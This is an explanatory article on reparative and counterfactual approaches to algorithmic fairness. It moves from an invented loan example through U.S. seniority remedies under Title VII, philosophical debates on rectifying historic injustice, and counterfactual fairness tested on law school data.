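# Training algorithms to redress past discrimination rather than to equalise outcomes between groups

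## What it means to aim at a world without past discrimination

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, law and philosophy that studies how organisations use statistical predictions to make decisions about people. Banks predict who will repay a loan, employers who will do well in a job, and courts who will reoffend. The predictions come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Because those records come from societies that discriminated, a program fitted to them tends to reproduce that discrimination.

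Most proposals for making algorithms fair compare groups. Under these proposals, a bank's model is fair if the bank approves men and women at the same rate, or makes mistakes about them equally often. In a smaller body of work, the decision-maker instead identifies a particular past wrong, such as a housing policy that kept some families from buying homes, estimates what the applicants' data or the decisions about them would have been without it, and decides based on that estimate. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), a study of public opinion, describes how a designer could optimise an algorithm to redress historically discriminatory policies instead of trying to equalise outcomes between groups.

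A reparative or affirmative algorithm is meant to repair the effects of past discrimination, often by favouring the people that discrimination harmed. The counterfactual target is the data or decisions that would exist if the specified discrimination had not happened, and the decision rule should reproduce it. An algorithm can be affirmative without such a target, for instance if its designer adds a few points to every score in a disadvantaged group.

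### The rival aims

In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes the structure that prediction-based decisions share in lending, hiring and similar fields. The organisation knows some facts about each applicant and wants to predict a future outcome, such as repayment. A model turns the facts into a score, and a decision rule turns the score into a yes or no, in the simplest case by a single cut-off.

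The simplest aim is to make the score match what will actually happen and to apply the same cut-off to everyone. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, treat this as a notion of fairness in itself, since two people with the same score receive the same treatment whatever their group. But the single cut-off is the best rule only under strong assumptions. The score must come close to the true probability, and it must be possible to value each decision separately and on the same scale for everyone, so that refusing a loan for education counts the same as refusing one for a holiday home.

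A single cut-off usually gives unequal results because groups that differ in a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination) often have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. If 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would repay a loan, a bank with perfect foresight would approve the first group at twice the rate of the second.

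Researchers who object to such results have mostly proposed constraints on the comparison between groups. Demographic parity requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Equalised odds requires that each group have the same error rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay must get loans at the same rate in each group, and so must people who would default. Mitchell and colleagues report from earlier proofs that a scoring system can meet both constraints only if the groups' base rates are equal or the score carries no information about the outcome.

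A decision-maker can check either constraint without knowing why the groups differ. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, regard this as a serious defect and illustrate it with American higher education. East Asian students are better represented than white students despite historical discrimination against them, while Black students are less well represented than white students because of historical discrimination. Both gaps violate demographic parity, so a university that simply enforced parity would treat them alike. A decision-maker who aims for the outcomes that would exist without past discrimination first has to find out what caused each gap.

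### Ten loan applicants

An invented example shows how much the aims differ. Five loan applicants from group A have savings of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, an average of $50,000. Five from group B have $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, an average of $30,000. The bank lends to anyone with $40,000 or more. Suppose a past policy cost each member of group B $15,000. The policy then accounts for $15,000 of the $20,000 gap between the averages, and other causes for the remaining $5,000.

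To work out who would have qualified without the policy, the bank needs a causal model, which is a set of equations or a graph that shows which variables influence which. Here the model needs only one equation, in which a group B member's actual savings equal their savings without the policy minus $15,000. The bank therefore adds $15,000 to the actual savings of each member of group B, then applies its usual cut-off to everyone. Each adjusted figure is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have been true if something had happened differently.

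Group A's decisions stay the same throughout, with four of five approved. Group B's do not.

| Actual savings (group B) | Savings without the policy | Decision on actual savings | Decision under demographic parity | Decision with the policy's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $25,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| $20,000 | $35,000 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| $30,000 | $45,000 | refuse | approve | approve |
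| $40,000 | $55,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| $50,000 | $65,000 | approve | approve | approve |

Based on actual savings, the bank approves two people in group B. Under demographic parity it approves four, to match group A. It could also reach parity by refusing two more people in group A, since parity requires only that the approval rates be equal. If the policy's effect on savings is removed, the bank approves three people in group B. Redress narrows the gap in approvals without closing it, because the policy caused only part of the gap in savings.

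The result depends on the size of the estimate. Had the policy cost each person only $5,000, removing its effect would change no decisions. At $20,000, redress and parity would coincide, and at $30,000 the bank would approve all five applicants in group B and overshoot parity. Even an accurate estimate of the average loss does not settle which individuals to approve, because the harm may be spread unevenly. Suppose the policy took $37,500 each from the applicants who now have $10,000 and $50,000, and nothing from the other three. The average loss is still $15,000 and the bank still approves three people, but the applicant with $10,000 gets a loan and the applicant with $30,000 does not.

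If everyone with at least $40,000 would repay and everyone else would default, deciding on actual savings produces no errors in either group. It therefore satisfies equalised odds, even though it approves 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The redress rule violates equalised odds because the bank lends to one of the three people in group B who would default and to nobody in group A who would. Under the counterfactual target, however, that loan is correct, because the applicant would have repaid with $45,000. Whether redress reduces accuracy therefore depends on whether decisions are scored against actual or counterfactual outcomes.

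The bank could carry out the redress rule by adding $15,000 to the recorded savings of each applicant in group B, or by leaving the records alone and lowering group B's cut-off to $25,000. Both methods lead to the same approvals. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues for the second method, on the grounds that the prediction should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and the rule for distributing benefits should correct for them. This method also has a practical advantage in lending, because a bank that has overwritten its records may no longer know which borrowers are at risk.

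### Wrong records, and accurate records of a wrong

The bank's figures in the savings example are correct, but such figures are often wrong, and a correction has a different effect in each case. Label bias is an error in the recorded outcome, as when an employer recorded qualified people as unqualified. Historical bias is a real, correctly recorded difference between groups that past discrimination caused.

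The same data can be a misleading record or an accurate record of unequal circumstances. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) takes up an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns in which a bank's files show women repaying loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more lenient towards men and let them pay late, so that equally reliable borrowers ended up with different credit histories. Or women may have been single parents more often and found repayment harder, in which case the record is accurate. The repayment data alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires evidence of how lenders treated late payers or how borrowers lived.

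If the bank's records are inaccurate because it was lenient towards men, correcting for that leniency tells it more about who will repay and should improve its forecasts. But if the records are accurate, the correction moves the bank's figures away from present facts. The single mother would have been a safer borrower in a more equal society, so the corrected figures understate the risk of lending to her now.

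Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar but broader distinction. They use "statistical bias" for a mismatch between the data and the world, and "societal bias" for data that accurately describe an objectionable social arrangement. Statistical bias includes incomplete data as well as wrong outcomes. For example, some credit files count only loans from formal banks and so understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally, and a bank never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

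Terminology varies, which makes papers hard to compare. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) generates artificial data to test methods of correction. It simulates label bias by changing some favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones with a chosen probability. It has separate settings for errors in applicants' other characteristics and for historical differences in them, but only one for everything that distorts the outcome, whether careless record-keeping or past systemic bias. A single setting is convenient for producing data, though it combines the two cases that someone deciding about redress most needs to separate.

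### What one has to assume about people and data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement about fairness to researchers' unstated assumptions. They separate the qualities a decision-maker would like to base decisions on, such as an applicant's ability, from the measurements available, such as test scores. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so any claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about them.

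One such assumption is "what you see is what you get", which holds that the measurements preserve the real differences between people, up to a small error. If this is true, a decision-maker who treats people with similar measurements alike also treats people who are truly similar alike. The other is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same underlying distribution of the relevant qualities, whatever the data show. If this is true, equalising decisions between groups ensures that the process as a whole does not widen the differences between them. Friedler and colleagues show that if it is false, equalising decisions disadvantages whichever group is better at the task. A later paper, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), also traces the choice between demographic parity and equalised odds to beliefs about how biased the observed data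 are.

A counterfactual target fits neither assumption well. In the savings example, the figures are accurate, so what the bank sees is what it gets. Yet it approves a member of group B with $30,000 and refuses a member of group A with the same amount. The refused applicant will see this as unequal treatment, and it is if present savings are the right basis for the decision. To defend the decision, the bank has to argue that they are the wrong basis, and that it should compare the refused applicant's $30,000 with the $45,000 the other applicant would have had without past discrimination. The bank also does not assume that the groups are equal beneath the data, since it leaves $5,000 of the gap in place.

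Friedler and colleagues allowed for something close to this. In their second reading of "we're all equal", the groups do differ, but the decision-maker treats them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. They combined both readings into one axiom because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that the two readings differ morally. They add a further stage, people's potential at birth, and use "life's bias" for whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability. Some of this bias is unjust, as when poorer candidates have to take odd jobs while richer ones do unpaid internships, but some arguably is not. On one philosophical view, parents who read bedtime stories to their children treat nobody unjustly, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others.

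Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the general rule that parity is the right demand whenever groups start out equal and injustice then separates them. Evidence of an unjust cause is therefore not enough by itself to justify equal rates. A counterfactual target requires only a judgement that one specified policy was wrong and an estimate of what the policy did. However, it does not establish whether the rest of the gap is acceptable. The remaining $5,000 might reflect free choices or another injustice that nobody has yet specified.

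### Deciding as if, and repairing

The applicant with $30,000 gets her loan because she would have had $45,000, but she still has only $30,000. If that is too little to cover the repayments, the loan may leave her worse off. Mitchell and colleagues note that lending to someone who can't repay can damage that person's credit score, though they add that the ability to repay may depend heavily on the loan's terms.

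Deciding as if the wrong had not happened therefore differs from choosing decisions that move the actual world towards the state it would have been in. All five members of group B lost $15,000, but the as-if rule changes the outcome for only one of them. The applicants with $40,000 and $50,000 receive loans they would have received anyway, and those with $10,000 and $20,000 receive nothing. Grants of $15,000 to each member would cost $75,000 and would raise their savings to what they would have been without the wrong. The bank could then apply its ordinary cut-off and would approve the same three people, who would now have the money. The two approaches are closer when the decision itself restores what the wrong took away, as when an employer gives a job to someone it once turned down because of race.

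Fazelpour and Lipton make the general point using the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory in political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a just world and recommend whatever makes the present one look more like it. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual injustice and ask what caused it, what would remedy it, and who should provide the remedy. Imitating the ideal can block the remedy. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson on the argument that institutions should ignore race now because a just society would, an argument that rules out policies meant to undo the effects of racism. A bank that did not know its applicants' groups could not apply even the as-if rule in the savings example.

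Their criticism applies to causal methods as well as parity. A causal model may show that race affected schooling and that schooling affected hiring without establishing how much of the result an employer, rather than the school system, has a duty to correct. A bank that never took part in the policy could reasonably ask why it should pay for repair through its loans. Repair also requires a second causal model, which predicts how the decision will affect the borrower, whereas the as-if rule requires only a model of the past wrong's effects.

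### Origins of the proposal

Much of the case against aiming at equality between groups comes from Davis, Williams and Yang's *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They criticise what they call algorithmic idealism, the habit of designing systems as if society already rewarded merit and treating unequal results as glitches to be corrected. They apply this criticism to three kinds of method: hiding protected attributes from the model, equalising approval or error rates, and calibration, which requires that a given risk score correspond to the same actual risk in every group. They call for replacing equality with equity, which means directing resources to people according to need and historical disadvantage.

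Amazon's recruitment tool is one of the main examples in *Algorithmic Reparation*. The company built it in 2014 without using gender as an input, but trained it on ten years of its own employment data, most of it about men. The tool marked down graduates of women's colleges and members of women's organisations, and it kept using proxies for gender after engineers tried to fix it. Amazon eventually abandoned it. *Algorithmic Reparation* argues that a reparative version would make gender a primary variable and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and that if that proved unworkable, the company should not use machine learning to hire at all.

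The Amazon case is good evidence against hiding the protected attribute, but weaker evidence against parity, because the tool never had to satisfy it. The other leading example in *Algorithmic Reparation*, a tool for predicting reoffending, is similarly weak evidence against parity, since journalists criticised it precisely because its error rates differed by race. *Algorithmic Reparation* also gives the direction of its proposed remedy but not the size, and does not say how many points an applicant should gain. A footnote sets aside causal approaches to fairness as not yet in mainstream use and open to similar criticism. The counterfactual target does determine the size of the remedy, at least in principle, and later studies of mortgage lending tried to estimate it in dollars.

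Davis and Williams restated the argument at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026). They hold that efforts towards fairness have so far failed and that the ethics of algorithms should rest on repair and redress instead. They propose a reparative research programme and work through two speculative designs, a dating app for Black women and femmes and a legal paradigm called "Power-to-Prove".

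Both works use the word reparation more loosely than lawyers do. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that legal reparation requires an identifiable wrongdoer, identifiable victims and a demonstrable link between the wrongful act and the harm. They deliberately drop these conditions because, they argue, structural oppression works through many institutions at once and seldom leaves the evidence needed to meet them. A counterfactual target restores part of the legal standard, because calculating what a wrong changed requires specifying the wrong and whom it affected.

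## Job seniority and land claims: how courts and philosophers reconstruct what would have happened

American courts were working out what would have happened without discrimination long before computer scientists took up the problem. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which took effect on July 2, 1965, banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A judge who finds a violation can order the employer to hire the people it turned away and to pay the wages they lost. In the 1970s the Supreme Court had to decide whether these workers should also get the seniority they would have built up if the employer had hired them when they first applied.

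### Rightful place

Bowman Transportation, a trucking company, discriminated against Black applicants for long-distance driving jobs. A trial judge ordered the company to consider them first for future vacancies but refused to give them seniority for the years they had missed. In *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that refusal and held that victims of discriminatory hiring should ordinarily receive seniority dating from their application.

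Seniority at Bowman affected drivers' pay, because the company paid by the mile and gave each route to the most senior driver who bid for it. Seniority also determined the order of layoffs, the length of holidays and the size of pensions. Without a remedy, a driver whom Bowman rejected in 1970 and hired in 1976 would have ranked below everyone who joined in between for as long as they all worked there. Lawyers call the position he would have reached without the rejection his "rightful place". The remedy moves him up the seniority list without changing the system's rules.

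Backdated seniority does not fully recreate the past. In an invented example, a company needs one driver in January and another in February. Adams applies for the January job, but the company rejects him because he is Black and hires Carr. Bell applies in February, and the company rejects him for the same reason and hires Dunn. Years later, a court orders the company to hire Adams and Bell, with seniority dating from their applications.

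| Place in the seniority order | Before the remedy | Without discrimination | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carr | Adams | Adams |
| 2 | Dunn | Bell | Carr |
| 3 | | | Bell |
| 4 | | | Dunn |

Bell comes third when he should have been second. If the company later cuts back to two drivers, he loses a job he would have kept without the discrimination. The court could put him second only by taking away Carr's seniority or his job, which the applicants in *Franks* did not ask for. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, described the result as a sharing of the burden between the victims and the other employees.

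Justice Powell dissented from this part of the ruling because it harms workers like Dunn, who drops from second to fourth without having done anything wrong. The employer pays for back-dated pensions and holidays, but back-dated rank disadvantages only other workers. Bowman's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the company had no tangible interest in whether the applicants received that rank. Powell concluded that this part of the remedy would not deter employers from discriminating. Chief Justice Burger preferred "front pay", a cash award from the employer in place of higher rank.

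The majority replied that when one worker gains rank, another always loses it, so refusing relief on this ground would mean refusing it in almost every case. It also did not regard seniority as untouchable, since Congress had already given returning soldiers the seniority they would have earned at home. Powell's point about who bears the burden is still a good one, but it does not show that Bell should rank below Dunn. An employer could compensate Dunn in cash as easily as Bell, and the majority left open whether courts could order that. The burden on Bowman's other drivers was also small in practice, because by the time of the hearing the company had hired only about six of the 166 rejected applicants who had claimed the necessary qualifications.

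### Who would have got the job

The victims in *Franks* had applied for the jobs they were denied. A year later, in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Court considered a freight company that had steered Black and Spanish-surnamed workers into local driving and truck servicing and kept them out of long-distance driving. Many of these workers had never applied for a long-distance job. The trial judge had sorted them by the strength of the evidence. Thirty people with convincing proof of harm received seniority back to July 1965, and four probable victims received it back to January 1971, when the government filed its company-wide suit. More than 300 others, about whom there was no evidence either way, received priority for jobs but no back-dated seniority. An appeals court treated all of them as victims. The Supreme Court rejected both solutions and required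 a separate decision about each person.

The Court presumed that people who applied after July 1965 and were rejected had been rejected because of discrimination. The company could rebut this by showing that it had no vacancy at the time, or that the applicant did not meet the standards it applied to the people it hired. The Court reasoned that a company that discriminates as a matter of policy has probably done so in any given case, and that the company has better access to the evidence because it keeps the records. The Court had already recognised in *Franks* that it is hard to prove how well a rejected applicant would have performed, and it saw no reason to place that burden on the victim rather than the wrongdoer.

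The Court reasoned that workers who had never applied could be victims too, because a "Whites Only" sign on the hiring-office door harms more people than the few who ignore it and go in. But these workers had to prove that they would have applied if the company had not discriminated. This was not obvious, because local drivers had regular hours and did not spend long periods away from home. Many white local drivers, whom the company had not excluded from long-distance jobs, seemed content to stay where they were, and at two California terminals local drivers earned more than long-distance drivers in 1971.

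The government argued that a worker who now accepted a transfer would have wanted one earlier. The Court disagreed, because a worker who transferred in the past would have started at the bottom of the seniority list, with the worst routes and the greatest risk of layoff, while the court-ordered transfer came with years of seniority. Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, thought present willingness was better evidence than the majority allowed. The same problem arises whenever someone infers past choices from present behaviour, since people may be responding to the remedy itself.

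Individual hearings cannot remove all the uncertainty. If the company rejected three qualified Black applicants for a single vacancy, at most one of them would have got the job, and there may be no evidence about which. The Court told the trial judge to weigh such applicants' circumstances against each other and accepted that recreating the past would involve "a degree of approximation and imprecision".

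The Court allowed no relief to workers who had suffered discrimination only before July 2, 1965, because Congress had protected existing seniority systems when it passed Title VII. A man the company rejected in June 1965 received nothing, while one it rejected that August could receive more than a decade of seniority. Marshall objected that the system rewarded seniority that the company had prevented Black workers from earning, and so injured them again each time they bid against a white colleague.

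### Corrective and distributive justice

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished corrective justice, which concerns undoing a wrong one party did to another, from distributive justice, which concerns whether a society or institution shares its benefits fairly. They can require different things. If someone steals a painting from a billionaire, corrective justice requires its return, even though the theft made the distribution of wealth slightly more equal.

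Corrective and distributive remedies both appear in a settlement that the company in *Teamsters* made with the government before the trial judge's decision. The company promised to offer its vacancies first to anyone the court identified as a victim. For the remaining vacancies, it promised to hire one Black or Spanish-surnamed person for every white person until the workforce at each terminal matched the population of the surrounding area. The promise to victims is corrective because it depends on what the company did and to whom. The hiring ratio is distributive in form, because it ends once the workforce reaches a set proportion and can benefit people the company never harmed.

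Title VII treats redress differently from demographic parity. It does not require an employer to favour a group merely because the employer's workforce does not match the wider population. The U.S. Supreme Court held that letting an identified victim use his rightful-place seniority is not such favouritism, because he competes with the rank he would have had without the discrimination. In a 1986 case the Court added that Title VII does not stop judges from ordering affirmative action as a remedy for past discrimination, although the Constitution limits remedies that take account of race.

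### Nozick's principle and the problem of free choice

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known general statement of the counterfactual approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick rejected the idea that justice requires a particular pattern of distribution. He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, however unequal the result. But few actual holdings have such a history, so he added a principle of rectification. Under this principle, society must use information about past injustices and their consequences to estimate what people would have held if the injustices had not occurred, and then bring actual holdings into line with that estimate. Where several outcomes were possible, Nozick allowed an average weighted by their probabilities. If the three applicants for one vacancy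 had equal chances of getting it, each would have a claim to a third of the job's value.

Nozick did not work out the principle in detail, and he saw that the necessary history would often be missing. Although he firmly opposed distributive patterns, he considered using one as a rough rule for such cases. The rule was to organise society so that its worst-off group did as well as possible, on the assumption that victims of past injustice and their descendants are more likely to be in that group.

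Rectification also takes things from people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Boxill, whose argument appears in course notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* (2021), used the example of a stolen bicycle that has passed to an innocent person. The owner is still entitled to it, so the present holder bears the loss. Burger had taken the opposite view of Bowman's drivers, comparing them to people who buy property in good faith. Narveson, in *Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, similarly emphasises buyers who had no reason to suspect a theft, and denies that the duty to rectify past injustice is comparable to the original duty to respect property. Neither comparison fits seniority very well, because a bicycle has one owner, while a court can move Dunn down the list and leave him in his job.

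Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, raised a deeper objection in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992). If settlers had not wrongfully taken a piece of land from a Maori group in the 1860s, its owners might have kept it for their descendants, or sold it at a fair price to an honest settler, who might have gambled it away. What became of the land would have depended on free choices that nobody made. Waldron doubted that there is any fact about how people would have used a freedom they never had. If there is none, better historical research would not help. Course notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* apply the point to slavery. If slaveholders had paid wages, some workers would have invested well and others badly, so a worker's estate might now be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

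Assuming that everyone would have chosen prudently gives a definite figure, but the assumption needs a justification. People who are free to choose often choose badly, and nobody owes them the wealth they would have had if they had chosen well.

A. John Simmons argued more modestly, in "Historical Rights and Fair Shares" (1995), that some judgements about the alternative history are secure even if most are not. For example, without violence and fraud, Native American nations would not have given up the land and resources they needed to survive, whatever else they might have sold. This sets a minimum for what was wrongly taken, though it does not show who should own valuable city land today. The employment cases avoid most of Waldron's problem because a court has to suppose only that a man who applied for a job would have accepted it and kept it for a few years.

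### Changed circumstances

Waldron's other main argument is that an injustice can be "superseded", meaning that a situation that was unjust when it arose may become just because circumstances have changed. This argument applies even if everyone knows exactly who would have held the land. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, gives the example of groups on a plain that each have their own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole. Later, a drought dries up all the other waterholes nearby. G would now have to share its water with F even if F had never invaded, so F's use of the waterhole has become what justice requires.

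In a harder version of the case, F has nowhere else to go partly because of the invasion. F's infant children, who took no part in it, would die on the journey to the next waterhole. Waldron accepts that G must share with them too, at least until they can safely leave. The conclusion about the children is difficult to reject, but it means that a wrongdoer can help to legitimise his gains by making them hard to reverse.

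Waldron's main real-world example is New Zealand. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Maori grievances, found that the British had acquired 34 million acres from the Ngai Tahu tribe for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron does not deny the injustice, but he argues that New Zealand now has about twenty times as many people as in 1840 and a completely different economy, so what justice required then cannot determine who should control the land today. He opposes returning land and political authority to their original holders as if nothing had changed, but accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due.

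Much of the criticism concerns how widely this argument applies. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, holds that it shows only that supersession can happen in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia is such a case. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's warning that supersession does not always happen and that whether it does depends on which changes matter morally. Simmons accepted that a growing population can reduce what a group may keep for itself, but argued that the group still has a right to a fair share of its own land, not just an equal claim on resources in general.

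In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison (2021) distinguishes restitution, which means returning what someone took, from reparation for the wrong of taking it. Changed circumstances can defeat a claim to restitution without affecting the claim to reparation. In the waterhole case, G has to share its water after the drought, but F still owes something for the years when it had no right to be there. Waldron allows for this by treating compensation as a separate question. Supersession is therefore a much stronger argument against returning land than against payment.

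American courts have reasoned similarly about land. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Oneida had bought back parts of their former reservation and claimed exemption from local property tax. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, largely because so much time had passed and the area had changed so greatly. *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi*, a post on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk, compares this ruling and an earlier one from Vermont to Waldron's suggestion that changed conditions might release New Zealand from its treaty with the Maori.

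### Fading claims

In "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1981), George Sher argued that claims weaken over generations even if circumstances stay much the same. Suppose a law school rejects a student because of his race, and without the rejection he would have become a rich lawyer. He has a claim against the school, but few people would say it owes him a successful lawyer's full income, because he would have had to earn it through years of work he has not done. Sher concluded that compensation should cover only the part of the difference between the actual and the alternative history that follows automatically from the wrong, not the part that depends on people's later actions. With each generation, later actions account for more of the difference, so after several centuries almost nothing is left to compensate.

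Rightful-place relief is hard to reconcile with this argument, because it credits Adams for years when he drove no trucks for the company. Powell similarly wrote that the existing drivers had earned their seniority by satisfactory work. But the company prevented Adams from doing that work, and a driver gains seniority mostly by staying in the job. Sher's discount is more convincing for rewards that require unusual talent or effort than for those that come with time.

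### Claimants who would not otherwise exist

Loss is usually measured by asking what a person would have had if the wrong had not happened, but this method fails for the longest-standing wrongs. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, so any large disruption of people's lives changes who exists a few generations later. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Without slavery, the ancestors of a Black American living today would have led different lives and had different children. She would never have been born, so it makes no sense to ask how much she would have had. The wrong to her ancestors is no less grave for that.

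Some philosophers answer by basing the claim on a more recent wrong. When slavery ended, the people it had injured were owed compensation and did not get it. If a mother's claim remained unpaid after her daughter's birth, the daughter grew up poorer than she would otherwise have been, and she already existed when the loss occurred. The daughter then had her own claim, which also went unpaid, and this harmed her children in turn. Sher himself defended a version of this argument in "Transgenerational Compensation" (2005).

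The size of the claim then depends on what each generation would have passed on. If the original debt was $10,000 and each parent would have passed on half of what they received, $625 would be left after four generations. If the unpaid debt also earned 3 per cent a year over a century, the figure would be about $12,000, and the facts of the original wrong don't determine which figure is right.

Another answer is to make a group the claimant. A tribe can outlive all its members, and it may also have existed had the injustice never happened, though with different members. This approach suits claims over land that a tribe held in common or treaties that it signed, but it is less suitable for Black Americans or for women, who never held property or signed agreements as a single body.

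A more radical reply is that the wrong has not ended. Douglas Sanderson's *Against Supersession* (abstract on Turtle Talk, 2011) argues that Waldron's objections fail in part because he treats wrongs as historic when they are also present wrongs against living Indigenous people. Marshall reasoned similarly in his dissent, where he thought the seniority system injured Black drivers anew whenever they used it. If this is right, the passage of generations and the non-identity problem matter little, because the victims are alive and still being wronged.

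Waldron argues that if circumstances have made the present distribution just, keeping it in place is not a continuing wrong. To answer him, a critic has to identify something people are doing now, such as breaking a treaty still in force or refusing to pay a debt, and show that it is unjust under present conditions.

### Four choices for a counterfactual target

Anyone who sets a counterfactual target has to decide which wrongs to remove. In *Teamsters* the Court removed only the company's own discrimination and took applicants' qualifications as they were. An applicant who lacked driving experience because other firms had refused to hire him would therefore have counted as unqualified. A court that also removed the other firms' discrimination would have helped him, but it would then have had to explain why it did not remove the effects of segregated schools too. A decision-maker can answer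 that it is responsible for only some wrongs, but it cannot determine which ones from data alone.

The starting date also matters. An earlier date usually covers more harm, but the reconstruction must then include more free choices that nobody actually made, and beyond a certain point the claimants would never have been born. This non-identity problem doesn't arise if the wrong began when all the claimants were already alive. The workers in the freight case were all alive by their starting date of July 2, 1965, although Congress chose that date for other reasons.

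The designer must also specify whose position the target reconstructs. The Court required different proof from applicants and non-applicants. A bank or university with thousands of applicants is more likely to estimate an average loss for a group, which avoids the hearings but, as in the savings example, does not show how unevenly the harm may have been spread. If the group includes descendants, the designer also needs a rule for how much of the loss they inherit.

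Finally, a reconstruction has to hold fixed some of what happened after the wrong. Brennan's majority left Carr and Dunn in their jobs, Sher excluded gains that people would have had to work for, and Waldron would take today's population as given. In a causal model, the designer makes this choice for every variable that the wrong might have affected. Suppose the housing policy in the savings example cost each family $15,000, and one daughter missed college and earned less as a result. A model that holds her education fixed adds $15,000 to her savings, while one that lets it change also adds whatever she would have saved from the higher salary, minus the cost of her degree.

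## University admissions: asking what an applicant would have scored in another group

The choice between holding a person's education fixed and letting it change also arises with test scores in university admissions. Suppose women score lower on an entrance test because they had less help preparing for it. An admissions rule can treat a woman like a man with the same score, or like a man with the score she would have had if she had been male. Computer scientists have worked out both rules in detail. They ask what would have happened to an applicant if she had belonged to another group, whereas the Supreme Court asked what would have happened to a driver if the company had not discriminated.

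### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the criterion on which much of this work builds. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, allowing for everything else about her that would have changed as a result. In symbols, let G be the person's group, X the other recorded facts about her, such as her grades, and Ŷ(g) the prediction she would receive if her group were g. A rule is counterfactually fair if, for every person with group g and facts x, every other group g′ and every possible prediction y:

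P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

The facts after the vertical bar are the same on both sides, so the formula compares one person with herself in another group. It uses probabilities because the recorded facts may not determine exactly what would have happened to her.

Calculating what an applicant would have scored in another group takes three steps. In an invented model, a test score equals an applicant's aptitude, plus 5 points for men because they get better coaching. A woman scores 70. The first step is to infer her unobserved aptitude, which is 70. The second is to change her sex to male in the model while keeping her aptitude the same. The third is to recalculate her score, which becomes 75. A rule that admits people with scores of 72 or more is not counterfactually fair, because it rejects her but would admit her if she were a man. A rule based on aptitude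 is fair, because her aptitude is 70 either way. More generally, any rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that group membership does not influence. Few recorded facts about a person meet that condition, so the designer usually has to estimate unobserved ones.

Hiding the protected attribute failed at Amazon, and Kusner and colleagues give an example in which it causes the unfairness. A car insurer knows that aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also buy red cars more often, though they drive no more aggressively. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group. Using race as well would let it work out how much a red car reveals about a particular owner's driving.

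### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the criterion on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from undergraduate grades, law school entrance test score, race and sex. They compared four rules by root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Rule | What it uses | Error |
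|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, test score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and test score | 0.894 |
| Fair K | An estimate of the student's knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | The parts of the grades and test score that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |

Fair K relies on a causal model in which a hidden quantity called knowledge has the same distribution in every group. Knowledge raises undergraduate grades, test scores and first-year grades, while race and sex affect all three independently of knowledge. The program estimates each student's knowledge and makes its prediction from that alone. Fair Add predicts each student's grades and test score from race and sex, without using a hidden quantity, then keeps only the difference between the prediction and the actual result. If one group averages 3.0 and another 3.4, a student with 3.2 in the first group counts the same as a student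 with 3.6 in the second.

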